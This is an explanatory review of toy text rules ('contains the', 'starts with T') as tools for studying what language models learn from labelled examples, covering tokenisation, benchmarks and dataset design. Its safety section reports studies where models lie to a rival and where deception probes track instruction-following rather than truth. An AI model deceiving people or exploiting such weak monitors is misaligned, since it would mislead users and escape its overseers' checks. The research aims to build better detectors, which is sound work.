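# Simple text rules as tests of what language models learn from labelled examples

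## What toy text rules are and why they are used

A toy rule is a simple rule that an experimenter picks to decide the label of every text, such as "contains the word 'the'", "uses a first-person pronoun" or "starts with the letter T". Researchers label a set of texts by the rule, show the labelled texts to a language model, and study what the model learned. Because the experimenter knows the rule, they can check whether the model learned it or another rule that happened to fit the labels, and whether the model can put what it learned into words.

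The labels on these six sentences come from one simple rule:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The dog slept near the fire. | yes |
| My aunt sells old maps. | no |
| The train left before the storm. | yes |
| Rain ruins a good picnic. | no |
| Some birds sing at night. | no |
| The singer forgot the second verse. | yes |

Most readers will find a rule quickly, though they won't all find the same one. Every "yes" sentence contains "the", and no "no" sentence does. But every "yes" sentence also starts with T, runs to six words where the others have five, and has its verb in the past tense. Each one even contains the letter "f", which the others all lack. That makes five rules, and the six sentences give no reason to pick one over another. It takes new sentences to pull them apart:

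| Rule | Tom sells the old piano. | We found a red kite. | Few people in my office like the coffee. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "the" | yes | no | yes |
| Starts with T | yes | no | no |
| Has more than five words | no | no | yes |
| Has a past-tense verb | no | yes | no |
| Contains the letter "f" | no | yes | yes |

No two rows match, so if a learner had learned one of the five rules from the first six sentences, its answers to these three would show which one.

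### How a model learns from labelled examples

A labelled example is a text paired with its label. Researchers give such examples to a language model in two main ways. With fine-tuning, they train the model further on the examples, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. With in-context learning, they leave the weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, followed by a new text for the model to label.

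Prompting uses far fewer examples than fine-tuning. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used 16 examples in each prompt, eight per label. For fine-tuning, *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used datasets of 50,000 sentences each. The labels are usually symbols such as 0 and 1, since a label like "short" would reveal the rule.

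A language model also takes in text differently from a human reader. It receives tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. The rule "contains 'the'" concerns one very common token, but "contains the letter 'f'" depends on the spelling of thousands of tokens, which the model doesn't receive directly. A rule that takes one short line of code may therefore be hard for a model to learn. Warstadt and colleagues warn of this for RoBERTa, the language model they studied, which splits rarer words into pieces. The splitting doesn't explain every failure, though. When Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, restricted their texts to words that GPT-3 takes in as single tokens, its accuracy hardly improved.

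### Why examples alone cannot settle the rule

More examples would rule out some of the five candidates above, but they could never narrow the possible rules to one, because each example fixes the label of one text and leaves the label of every unseen text open. Warstadt and colleagues note that infinitely many decision functions fit any finite training set. For example, Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model with a perfect score on "contains the word 'lizard'" could be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a word they invented. A test would reveal the difference only if someone thought to include a sentence with "zyrpluk" but not "lizard".

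*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho et al., 2026) connects the problem of inferring a rule from examples to the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and W. V. Quine, and to the case of someone who points at objects and says words in a language the listener doesn't know. The listener has to guess whether the words mean colours, shapes or something else, and any number of guesses fit the pointing. Communication still works when both sides consider roughly the same short list of possible meanings.

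A learner needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data. Gordon and desJardins start from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the examples. The word is not a criticism here, since a learner without any bias could only memorise. The most common bias, according to the textbook section *7.6 Limitations*, is to choose the simplest rule that fits, and what counts as simplest depends on the language used to write the rules. For a programmer, the rule about the letter "f" is as simple as "contains 'the'", but most people reading the six sentences would never think of it. Researchers have to find out by experiment which rules are simple for a language model.

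### The difficulty with real tasks

When a model learns a task that people care about, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, it can be hard to tell which feature it is using. Si and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which every example with label 1 is a positive film review and every example with label 0 is a negative restaurant review. A model that labels further reviews of these two kinds correctly may be sorting by sentiment or by topic, and its score will be the same either way. Keeping to one topic removes that confusion but leaves others, because favourable reviews may also be longer, end in exclamation marks more often, or use the word "nice". When Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on reviews in which such features disagreed with sentiment, it mostly went by sentiment. The model's bias therefore matched the intended task, but they could only learn this by finding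 reviews that separated sentiment from the other features.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is harder still. No program can compute whether a reply is sycophantic, because a reply that agrees with the user may be flattery or the user may be right. If the sycophantic replies in a dataset all went to users who were seeking approval, a classifier could score perfectly by detecting those users, without using the reply. Researchers often respond by narrowing the concept. For example, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses the word only for what it calls "correct–incorrect sycophancy". This makes the labels easier to assign but probably leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by the term.

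It is also unclear what a failure means with concepts like these. Spangher and colleagues had one model label texts according to a description, then gave the labelled texts to a second model and asked it to write a description that would have produced the labels. They tested 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review. For 65 of them, recovery levelled off below that for simple mechanical rules as the models grew more capable. Many of these 65, including "comic voice", concerned identity and social groups. The models may lack these concepts, or the concepts may be too vague for there to be much to recover. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because human annotators agree moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that gave the models trouble, but showing this requires a separate study of people.

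### What a toy rule makes possible

A program computes the true label for a toy rule, so there are no annotators to disagree. When the model's answer differs from the program's, the model is wrong. Spangher and colleagues used rules such as "this text contains at least one question mark" alongside their vaguer concepts for this reason.

Examples are also easy to produce in practically unlimited numbers. Warstadt and colleagues generated theirs from sentence templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. The sentences can be implausible, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes", but this does little harm if the rule concerns the form of the verb, because plausibility doesn't affect the label.

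An experimenter can also combine two rules. Combining "contains 'the'" with "has a past-tense verb" gives four kinds of sentence: "The dog slept", "The dog sleeps", "A dog slept" and "A dog sleeps". The experimenter can write as many of each as the design needs, train on only the first and last kinds, and keep the other two for the test. In ordinary text the experimenter doesn't control the proportions, and for a pair like sentiment and topic, someone has to search for examples of the rare combinations.

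One sentence can also state a toy rule completely, whereas no description of sycophancy could be as complete. If a researcher asks a model what rule it followed, the model can reply "the text contains the word 'the'", and a grader can mark that reply right or wrong.

Small families of rules also make it easier to tell whether a model has made a mistake, as Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) stress in *Beyond Prediction*. When several rules fit the examples, a model that names the "wrong" one may have made no mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore fixed a closed family of candidate rules in advance and checked, by enumeration and by proof, that only one candidate fit their examples, so they could fairly attribute a failure to the model. This guarantee holds only within the chosen family, and a "zyrpluk" rule would fall outside it.

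### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Did the model learn the rule?" can mean at least four things, and they need different experiments.

1. Can the model detect the feature at all? The experimenter trains it on examples where only that feature predicts the label, and sees whether it succeeds.
2. Does the model follow the rule on new texts, including texts unlike the ones it learned from?
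3. When two rules fit the examples equally well, which does the model prefer? This takes new texts on which the two give opposite labels.
4. Can the model state the rule in words?

A good result on one of these is little evidence about the others. Warstadt and colleagues found that models learned to detect grammatical features after fairly little training on text, but still preferred to sort sentences by cruder features, such as the presence of "the", whenever both kinds of feature fitted the labels.

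A language model can also follow a rule without being able to state it accurately. Liu and colleagues described items by seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and labelled them by rules that depended on a few of the attributes. Four language models saw 100 or 200 labelled items and then labelled new ones. Separately, each model had to write down the rule. The models' direct answers were right 67% to 83% of the time, while the answers given by applying their written rules were right 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models typically erred by listing nearly every attribute as relevant, and none named exactly the right set.

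For the weaker results, that gap is between a partial skill and a nearly useless description of it, since a model that is right 67% of the time has hardly mastered the rule in practice. The four models also date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind the best current ones. Training can improve a model's ability to state the rules. After Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model on both tasks together, it recovered 97% of the rules in the family it had trained on and labelled 98% of new items correctly. Even with these caveats, the results show that accurate labelling doesn't prove a model can describe what it is doing.

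### Two things called a "probe"

Much of this literature uses the word "probe" in two senses. Some researchers say they are probing a model when they train or prompt it with labelled examples and look at its answers. When the labels come from a toy rule, "toy-rule test" is a clearer name for that experiment.

In the other sense, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes a text. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a yes or a no. For instance, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* trains such probes to detect sycophancy at different places inside a model, and takes high accuracy as a sign that the activations there contain information about it.

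A linear probe and a toy-rule test can give different answers about the same model. The probe might identify past-tense sentences almost perfectly from the model's activations, even though the model sorts those sentences by the word "the" in the toy-rule test. The probe's success would be evidence that information about tense is present, but would leave open whether the model uses it. *Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, argues more generally that linear probes may pick up statistical regularities in the activations that play no part in the model's computation.

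### Why safety researchers care

Safety researchers train classifiers to catch lying, sabotage or harmful advice, and they train models to behave well. In both cases the system may learn a feature that merely accompanied the intended one. For example, if a classifier is meant to separate code from prose, but all the code in its training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, then "code or prose" and "Spanish or English" fit every example equally well. Fine-tuned language models have classified by language in this situation, labelling Spanish prose as code. This mistake is easy to spot because anyone can see what language a text is in. It would be much harder to spot if the intended feature were deception and the accompanying one were some pattern in the prompts that produced the deceptive examples. Similarly, if training rewards a model for hacking when instructed to, and the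 instruction only ever comes with security exercises, the model may learn to hack whenever a task looks like a security exercise.

Existing lie detectors have this problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight linear probes from earlier work that were meant to detect falsehood or deception, using tests that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, and the false reply, "[11]", follows it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests, and many tracked whether the reply followed instructions, or how likely the model was to produce it, more than whether it was true. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on data that included true and false answers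 in conflict with the instructions, and it passed all three tests. This suggests that the training examples cause much of the problem.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses the term "perfect aliasing" for the extreme case, when two labels agree on every training example and the training data can't show which one a probe measures. In his experiment, a model has to tell an ally a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. He trained a linear probe on conversations with allies and tested it on a model that lied to rivals every time. On the rival conversations, the probe ranked the two values of the bit almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This score was not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth, because a probe trained on both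 kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a leftover copy of the prompt, which stated the secret bit outright, but the information was still in the activations.

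## Choosing the rules and ordering them by abstraction

To find out what kinds of rule a model learns easily, an experimenter needs several kinds and a way to order them. A natural way is by how much a person has to know to apply each rule. The list below starts with a rule about a single letter and ends with one that requires a judgement about someone's conduct.

| Rung | Example rule | What it takes that the rung below does not |
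|---|---|---|
| Character | The text starts with T | (lowest rung) Knowing which letter comes first |
| Form of the text | The text is all in capitals | Telling capitals from small letters, and checking the whole text |
| One word | The text contains "the" | Knowing where words begin and end, so that "other" doesn't count |
| Closed class of words | The text contains a first-person pronoun | Knowing which words belong to the class |
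| Grammar | The main verb ends in "-ing" | Knowing how the words in a sentence depend on each other |
| Meaning | The text expresses a positive opinion | Knowing what the words mean, alone and together |
| Judgement | The reply is sycophantic | Knowing facts outside the text, and having a standard to judge by |

A few lines of code can apply the first three rules. The pronoun rule also needs a list of first-person pronouns: "I", "me", "my", "mine", "myself" and their plurals. The list stays short because pronouns are what linguists call a closed class, which hardly ever gains a new word. The rule fails only in odd cases such as "Henry I" or "a coal mine".

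A list of words can't show whether a sentence follows the grammar rule. "The man who is singing left early" and "The man who left early is singing" contain the same words, but only the second has "singing" in its main clause. An experimenter can still be sure of the labels by generating the sentences from templates, as Warstadt and colleagues did when they made this rule one of their nine features.

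Labels are no longer certain higher up the ladder. "I didn't look at my watch once" praises a film without a favourable word, and people will disagree about some reviews. Sycophantic replies are even harder to label. The top two rungs are therefore not toy rules, but they are included because researchers hope to use the lower rungs to learn about concepts like these.

Surface features are properties visible in the string itself, such as capitals or a given word, while abstract features take knowledge of grammar or meaning to recognise. The pronoun rule is a borderline case, because a program can check the text against a list of pronouns, but writing that list takes some knowledge of grammar.

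The rules are ordered by how abstract they are to a person. This order doesn't rank them by difficulty for a model, partly because of the form in which a model receives text.

### From letters to token numbers

Text reaches a language model in three steps.

1. A program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the text "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The space before a word belongs to the word's token.
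2. The tokeniser replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary.
3. For each number, the model looks up a long row of values, the token's embedding, which it acquired in training. The rest of the computation starts from these values.

After the second step, the text is a list of numbers and the letters are gone. A reader sees "the", "The" and "THE" as one word, but the tokeniser matches exact strings, so it treats them as three different strings, and " the" with a leading space as a fourth. The lower-case word in the middle of a sentence gets one number and the capitalised word at the start of a text gets another. "THE" gets its own number or, if the vocabulary lacks it, several numbers for its pieces.

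OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* lists the token numbers for a similar word in one vocabulary: 2266 for " red", 2297 for " Red" and 7738 for "Red" at the start of a sentence. These numbers don't show that the three tokens are the same word. Even close numbers would mean little, because tokens with adjacent numbers are only neighbours in a list, as Anthropic's *Tokens and embeddings* explains. OpenAI also warns that the numbers change between encodings, so a rule that involves one token in one model may involve several in another.

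This changes how demanding some of the rules are. There are about ten first-person pronouns, which become a few dozen numbers when versions with different capitals and spaces are counted. These words also behave alike in sentences, so a model is likely to represent them in similar ways. "Starts with T" covers "The", "Tom", "Train", "Twenty" and a great many other tokens that share only their first letter. A model can apply the rule to all of them only if it has learned how each one begins. The rule on the lowest rung can therefore require more knowledge than the pronoun rule three rungs above it.

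Models learn a good deal of spelling. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) repeat a suggestion from earlier research that related strings split into tokens in different ways, which gives models clues about the letters inside a token. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) asked models to spell single tokens after a few examples. Every model named the first letter correctly more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but stayed above 70% up to the fifth. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of tokens without error, and Amber-6.7B only 59%. So "starts with T" should be among the easier letter rules, and "contains the letter 'f'" among the harder ones.

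Capitals change the token numbers that a model receives as input. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) put the words that contained the answer to a question in capitals and the rest of the text in lower case. They then measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token. In all seven language models that answered without reasoning first, attention shifted towards the capitals. Accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, so a model can register capitals without using them well.

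### The H-Test

In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) built the H-Test, a set of ten tasks with very simple rules. Most of the models tested failed. In each task, the model is given short texts from two groups, A and B, and has to assign a new text to one of them. In the uppercase task, the A texts have one capital letter at a random place, as in "owl calculates in The hall adventurously", and the B texts have none. Other rules concern whether a text starts with a vowel, ends in punctuation, repeats a word or contains a hyphen.

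The prompt contained up to 50 labelled examples, half from each group, but never stated the rule. Lee and Lim tested the models on 200 new texts per task, also split evenly, so guessing gives 50%. The first six models below worked with text only and were given 50 examples. Lee and Lim tested the last two, which also accept images, in June 2024.

| Model | Uppercase | Starts with a vowel | Ends in punctuation |
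|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-2 Ultra | 50.5% | 51% | 48% |
| Claude 2 | 55.5% | 65% | 52% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 45.5% | 49% | 47.5% |
| Command-Light | 45.5% | 47.5% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Luminous Supreme | 49% | 49% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 75% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.5% | 89% | 74.5% |

On 200 texts, guessing scores between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases. All six text-only models fall inside that range on the uppercase task. Average scores barely changed between 4 examples and 50. Lee and Lim also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task, and it scored 50% after training on the uppercase task. Asking a model to reason before answering generally lowered scores. On one punctuation item, a model called Command wrote in its reasoning that "in the park" suggested nature and tranquillity, and did not mention punctuation.

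By contrast, four students each named all ten rules after seeing examples of every task. Each student got a different number of examples per task, from 4 to 50. The comparison with the models is not exact, because the students had to name the rules while the models had to label texts. Lee and Lim had also told the students to look for a linguistic rule, and gave starting patterns as an illustration to anyone who asked. Still, one student found every rule from 4 examples per task, while the text-only models stayed near chance with 50.

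Lee and Lim think the gap exists because a model that has only processed text lacks something that readers get from seeing and hearing words. They compare language models to Mary, the scientist in philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows every fact about colour but has never seen any because she has lived in a black-and-white room.

Their results give this explanation limited support. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which can both process images, did much better, but LLaVA 34B, an open model with vision added, averaged 55%. Lee and Lim say they can't explain the two successes. Their full results also show that, with 50 examples, Command scored 100% on the uppercase task and two others, and exactly 50% on the remaining seven. A model that gives the same answer every time would score exactly 50%, so something may have gone wrong in those runs. If the perfect scores are real, a text-only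 model solved the uppercase task.

Tokenisation better explains the results on the letter-level tasks, but it can't explain the whole pattern either. A final exclamation mark is often its own token, as in the "tiktoken is great!" example, yet the six text-only models also performed at chance on final punctuation.

The models may have been able to detect many of these features but failed to work out that the labels depended on them. Lee and Lim deliberately avoided direct questions such as "Does this sentence start with a vowel?", because a model could answer those by recalling that "Elephant" starts with E and that E is a vowel. The H-Test therefore tests whether a model can find the rule as well as apply it. The texts are full of animals, places and adverbs that could suggest wrong rules, and the reasoning about parks and tranquillity looks like a search among irrelevant features.

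### Letter-level tasks in newer models

Most later studies state the rule and ask the model to apply it, so the model doesn't have to guess what the labels mean. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters (weights). In one task, which was close to a toy rule, the models had to say whether a string contained a given letter. The five models tested with four examples and reasoning switched on all scored between 98% and 100%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered without reasoning and scored 77.5% on English words.

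Counting letters is harder than detecting one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to the 33% chance level when counting a letter in a word. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. Larger models do better, but finding a letter's position remains difficult. Uzan and Pinter tested seven models on words of four to ten letters. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time and found the position of its last occurrence 63% of the time. The seven models averaged 77% on counting and 32% on position.

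The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on whether the number of tokens in a word affects letter counting. Larni and colleagues asked models for the number of letters in English words, without examples or reasoning. Accuracy fell from 98% for words that form a single token to 46% for words of six or more tokens. Uzan and Pinter found almost no correlation between the number of tokens in a word and success at counting a given letter in it. But words with more tokens are usually longer, and Uzan and Pinter found that accuracy falls with length, so length may explain the drop that Larni and colleagues found.

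Larni and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by matching random strings to English words in length. The random strings break into more tokens, with about 1.9 letters per token compared with 3.2 for English. Models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 comparisons in which the two kinds of string differed clearly, so the difficulty probably comes from having many letters in one token. This fits Uzan and Pinter's finding that models locate a letter less reliably when it is in a long token.

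Reasoning helps with some rules but not others. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, 95% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it.

None of these studies covers the strongest closed models of late 2026, which are far ahead of GPT-4o. They probably have little trouble with rules about letters and capitals when they can reason at length or run code. Difficulty with these rules matters more when models answer directly, and for the small open models that researchers often fine-tune. Spangher and colleagues found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer performed at chance even on simple mechanical rules, although the rule was in the prompt.

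### What models learn first in pretraining

The rules can also be ordered by when a model learns the skills they require. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested about 20 copies of each model, saved during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, on 91 small tasks. A task counted as learned at the earliest copy whose accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%.

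Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying and working out whom a simple pronoun refers to came early, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, changing the form of words ("run" to "running"), translation, and then many harder tasks. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The average dropped to about 0.5 when Liu, Sun and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold for counting a task as learned with a set fraction of each model's own best score.

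So far this resembles the ladder, with form before grammar and grammar before meaning, but the match is loose. The uppercase task was to turn a single letter into its capital, such as "b" into "B", and had only 26 items. A model could master it without learning to tell whether a sentence is all in capitals. Producing an output is also a different skill from sorting texts by a rule.

The first-letter task fits the ordering by abstraction worst. Liu, Sun and colleagues built composite tasks by chaining simple ones, such as translating a word into French and giving the first letter of the result. They expected models to learn a composite no earlier than its parts, which held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases models learned the composite before one of its parts, and in three, all involving the first-letter task, before both. The simple version of that task used whole sentences ("the cat went up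 the tree" gives "t"), while the composites used single words, which may have made the simple version harder. If so, the difference in input length was enough to reverse the expected order.

The mismatch with human difficulty is even greater for spelling backwards. The models that Liu, Sun and colleagues followed learned to translate, but composites that required spelling backwards, such as turning "hello" into "ruojnob", usually stayed at zero throughout training. For a person who speaks no French, writing "bonjour" backwards is far easier than knowing that it means "hello".

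### Picking a set of rules

An experiment with one rule per level of abstraction can't separate the effect of the level from the quirks of the rule. Claude 2 scored 52% on the H-Test rule "ends in punctuation" and 75% on "ends in 'ly'", though both concern the last few characters of the text. Three or four rules per level give a much better idea of how much rules of the same kind differ. For single words, the set might include "the", a less common word such as "lizard", and a rare word that the tokeniser splits into pieces. For letters, it might include a first letter, a last letter and a letter anywhere in the text. Running the rules through the model's tokeniser shows which depend on a few tokens and which on thousands.

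It also helps to write each rule as code before making any examples, because the short English version leaves some decisions open. One is whether "The" counts as "the". If it doesn't, a sentence whose only "the" comes at the beginning gets the label "no", and the rule is partly about position. Another is whether a text in capitals still qualifies if it contains digits. The model will learn from the labels the code assigns, even where they differ from what the experimenter intended.

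The difficulty of each rule should then be measured separately for each model. One test is to train the model on examples where only that rule predicts the label, and measure how accurate it becomes and how many examples it needs. "Extractability" is a more formal measure of this kind. A second test is to state the rule and ask the model to apply it. A model that fails both tests probably can't detect the feature the rule depends on. If it applies the stated rule well but can't learn it from examples, it has trouble finding the rule, and a more capable model or clearer examples may help.

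These measurements go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 49.5% on the uppercase task at the end of 2023, and its GPT-4o scored 84.5% about six months later. An experimenter who had classed "one capital letter" as a hard rule based on the first score would have had to reclassify it after the second.

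## Building the labelled examples and checking that the model follows the rule

To test whether a model can learn the rule "contains a first-person pronoun" from labelled examples in a prompt, an experimenter could reasonably start with 16 examples, the number Si and colleagues used. The labels on these texts should fit the pronoun rule and as few other rules as possible.

### What 16 examples can exclude

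The rule "has an even number of letters" has nothing to do with pronouns and gives the same label as the pronoun rule on about half of all texts. Its chance of matching every example halves with each one added, reaching one in 65,536 for 16 examples. Out of 1,000 unrelated rules like it, about 0.015 would fit all 16 examples on average, so usually none would.

Other rules agree with the true one more often. A rule that agrees on a share p of all texts fits n examples with probability pⁿ:

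| Agreement with the true rule | Chance of fitting 16 examples | Chance of fitting 64 examples | Examples needed to bring the chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000015 | practically zero | 7 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.001 | 44 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 0.53 | 459 |

Sixteen examples eliminate almost all unrelated rules, but a rule that agrees with the intended one on 90% of inputs will still fit all 16 about one time in five. If the two rules agree on 99% of inputs, even 64 examples eliminate the wrong one only about half the time.

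The calculation assumes that the experimenter draws the texts at random and independently. Texts chosen deliberately can exclude wrong rules much faster, because a single text on which two rules disagree is enough to exclude the wrong one. They can also be much less effective than random texts, as with the six sentences about dogs, maps and trains, which were written to fit five rules at once.

### Near-duplicate rules

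For the pronoun rule, at least four near-duplicates deserve attention. Many first-person texts contain the pronoun "I", so a model could look for that word alone. It could also look for any capital I standing by itself, which gives the same answer except in texts such as "Part I". First-person texts often have a personal tone, and many of them tell a story, so a model could go by either of those instead. Five sentences are enough to tell all of these rules apart:

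| Test sentence | First-person pronoun | Pronoun "I" | Lone capital I | Personal tone | Tells a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please send us the invoice by Friday. | yes | no | no | no | no |
| I hereby enclose the invoice. | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Part I covers the tax rules. | no | no | yes | no | no |
| You'll adore this little café, honestly! | no | no | no | yes | no |
| The fox crept to the river, drank and ran off. | no | no | no | no | yes |

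The first sentence separates the pronoun rule from all four rivals, and the others help identify which rival a model has learned. The experimenter would want many sentences of each kind and should choose clear cases for the last two columns, since people can disagree about tone and what counts as a story.

Some sentences get different labels under the intended rule and under rules that closely resemble it. Including these sentences in the training examples rules out the similar rules, so the model has fewer ways to go wrong. If the experimenter keeps them all for the test instead, the model's answers show how it generalised from examples that fitted several rules.

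The labelling code can apply a slightly different rule from the intended one. If it converts each text to lower case before looking for "us", it will label "The US economy grew" as first-person. If it looks for "I" followed by a space, it will miss "I'm" and "I'll".

### Balance, length and topic

An experimenter usually wants as many "yes" texts as "no" texts, because otherwise a model can score well by always giving the same answer. This balance is hard to achieve when the rule is about a common word. If 5.5% of words are "the" and each word is an independent draw, a 20-word text lacks "the" about 32% of the time (0.945²⁰), and a 100-word text about 0.35% of the time (0.945¹⁰⁰). To find 100 texts of 100 words without "the", the experimenter would have to search through nearly 29,000. Real words aren't independent draws, and long texts without "the" are likely to be unusual ones, such as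 lists or strings of headlines. Collecting them would make "is a list" a new near-duplicate of the rule being tested.

The same arithmetic makes the label correlate with length. If half the texts in a collection have 20 words and half have 100, about 99% of the texts without "the" will be short, while about 60% of the texts with it will be long. If the experimenter picks equal numbers of each label from this collection, the rule "has more than 50 words" will give the right label 79% of the time. The pronoun rule has the same problem, because longer texts are also more likely to contain a pronoun. Matching the lengths of "yes" and "no" texts fixes this.

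Topic can be a worse problem. If all the "yes" texts come from personal blogs and all the "no" texts from news reports, "is a blog post" agrees with the true rule on every example, and more examples from the same two sources will never rule it out. *Competency Problems* (2021) proves more generally that, with any bias in how people collect texts, statistically significant correlations between single features and the label become more likely as the dataset grows. In the paper's ideal dataset, no single feature carries information about the label. A dataset for a toy rule about one word can't meet that standard for the word itself, but it is a good standard for all the other words.

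Pairs of almost identical sentences solve much of this. "My brother sold the car" and "Her brother sold the car" have opposite labels but the same topic, the same length and four of five words in common. However, if every "no" text comes from replacing "my" with "her", "his" or "their", the rule "has no third-person pronoun" also fits all the examples. The experimenter can avoid this by writing some "no" texts without any pronoun ("Anna's brother sold the car") and putting third-person pronouns in some "yes" texts ("My brother sold her car").

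No dataset can be balanced in every respect. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out that a model that can exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of words, so balancing each word separately still leaves shortcuts. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that nearly every feature will correlate with the label to some extent, and that picking out the correlations that matter requires knowledge of the subject. For a toy rule, the correlations that matter are those a model might plausibly use, so it helps to list the near-duplicates first.

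### Templates and the Zorro and BLiMP tests

Templates make balancing easier. A pattern such as "[possessive] [relative] [verb] the [object]" can produce thousands of matched pairs in which every word except the possessive is equally common under both labels. But the possessive comes first in all of these sentences, so a model could learn to check only the first word.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) shows how serious such accidents can be in two well-known grammar tests, BLiMP and Zorro, whose sentences come from templates. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, with each set testing one point of grammar. Zorro has 23 sets and uses simpler words.

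For each set, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule that ignored grammatical structure and used only features such as a word's position, its last letters or the length of the sentence. These rules averaged 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP, and solved 14 of the 23 Zorro sets and 14 of the 67 BLiMP sets perfectly. In one Zorro set, the grammatical sentence always had "the" as its third-last word. In another, it always contained "more" or "fewer". In some BLiMP sets, the grammatical sentence was the shorter of the two. BabyBERTa, a small language model trained on speech to children, averaged 78.91% on Zorro and 60.72% on BLiMP.

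This doesn't mean that language models pass these tests by counting words from the end, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that they do. The researchers could see the answers when they wrote their rules, but the models never trained on the answers, so they couldn't have learned that the third-last word predicted them. In a toy-rule test, the model does see the labels and could learn a shortcut like this, so the warning is more serious for toy rules than for the grammar tests.

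Experimenters can look for such shortcuts in their own data before testing any model. They can write a few dozen simple rules about the first word, the last word, the length and the presence of each common word, and check how well each one predicts the labels. If any rule other than the intended one does much better than chance, the data needs fixing. Natural sentences vary more in structure than templated ones but bring back the problems of topic and tone, so it helps to use some of each.

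### The words used as labels

The label words can also reveal the task to the model. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested Google's Flan-PaLM models on eleven classification tasks, with four examples per label. They varied whether the labels were meaningful words or arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar", and whether the prompt included instructions. Guessing would score 42.4%.

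| Model | Meaningful labels and instructions | Meaningful labels only | Instructions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9% | 61.6% | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 58.1% |

With arbitrary labels and no instructions, the smaller model was barely above chance. Much of its success with meaningful labels must therefore have come from the label words rather than from learning the task from the examples. The larger model learned something from the examples alone but also did far better with help. Both are old models, and Wei and colleagues found that training on many tasks with arbitrary labels considerably improved the ability to learn from examples alone.

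The last column is the relevant one for a toy-rule test, because there the model has only the examples to rely on. Calling the labels "personal" and "impersonal" would give the model a reason to classify by tone before it had read any examples.

Meaningful labels interfere most with learning a rule when they contradict it. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples for each of eight tasks, either with the normal labels or with the label words swapped, so that positive reviews carried the label for negative ones. Average accuracy, scored against the normal labels, was 79.3% with normal examples and 52.8% with swapped ones. On one set of film reviews, the model's answers matched the swapped labels 52.6% of the time and the usual meaning of the words otherwise.

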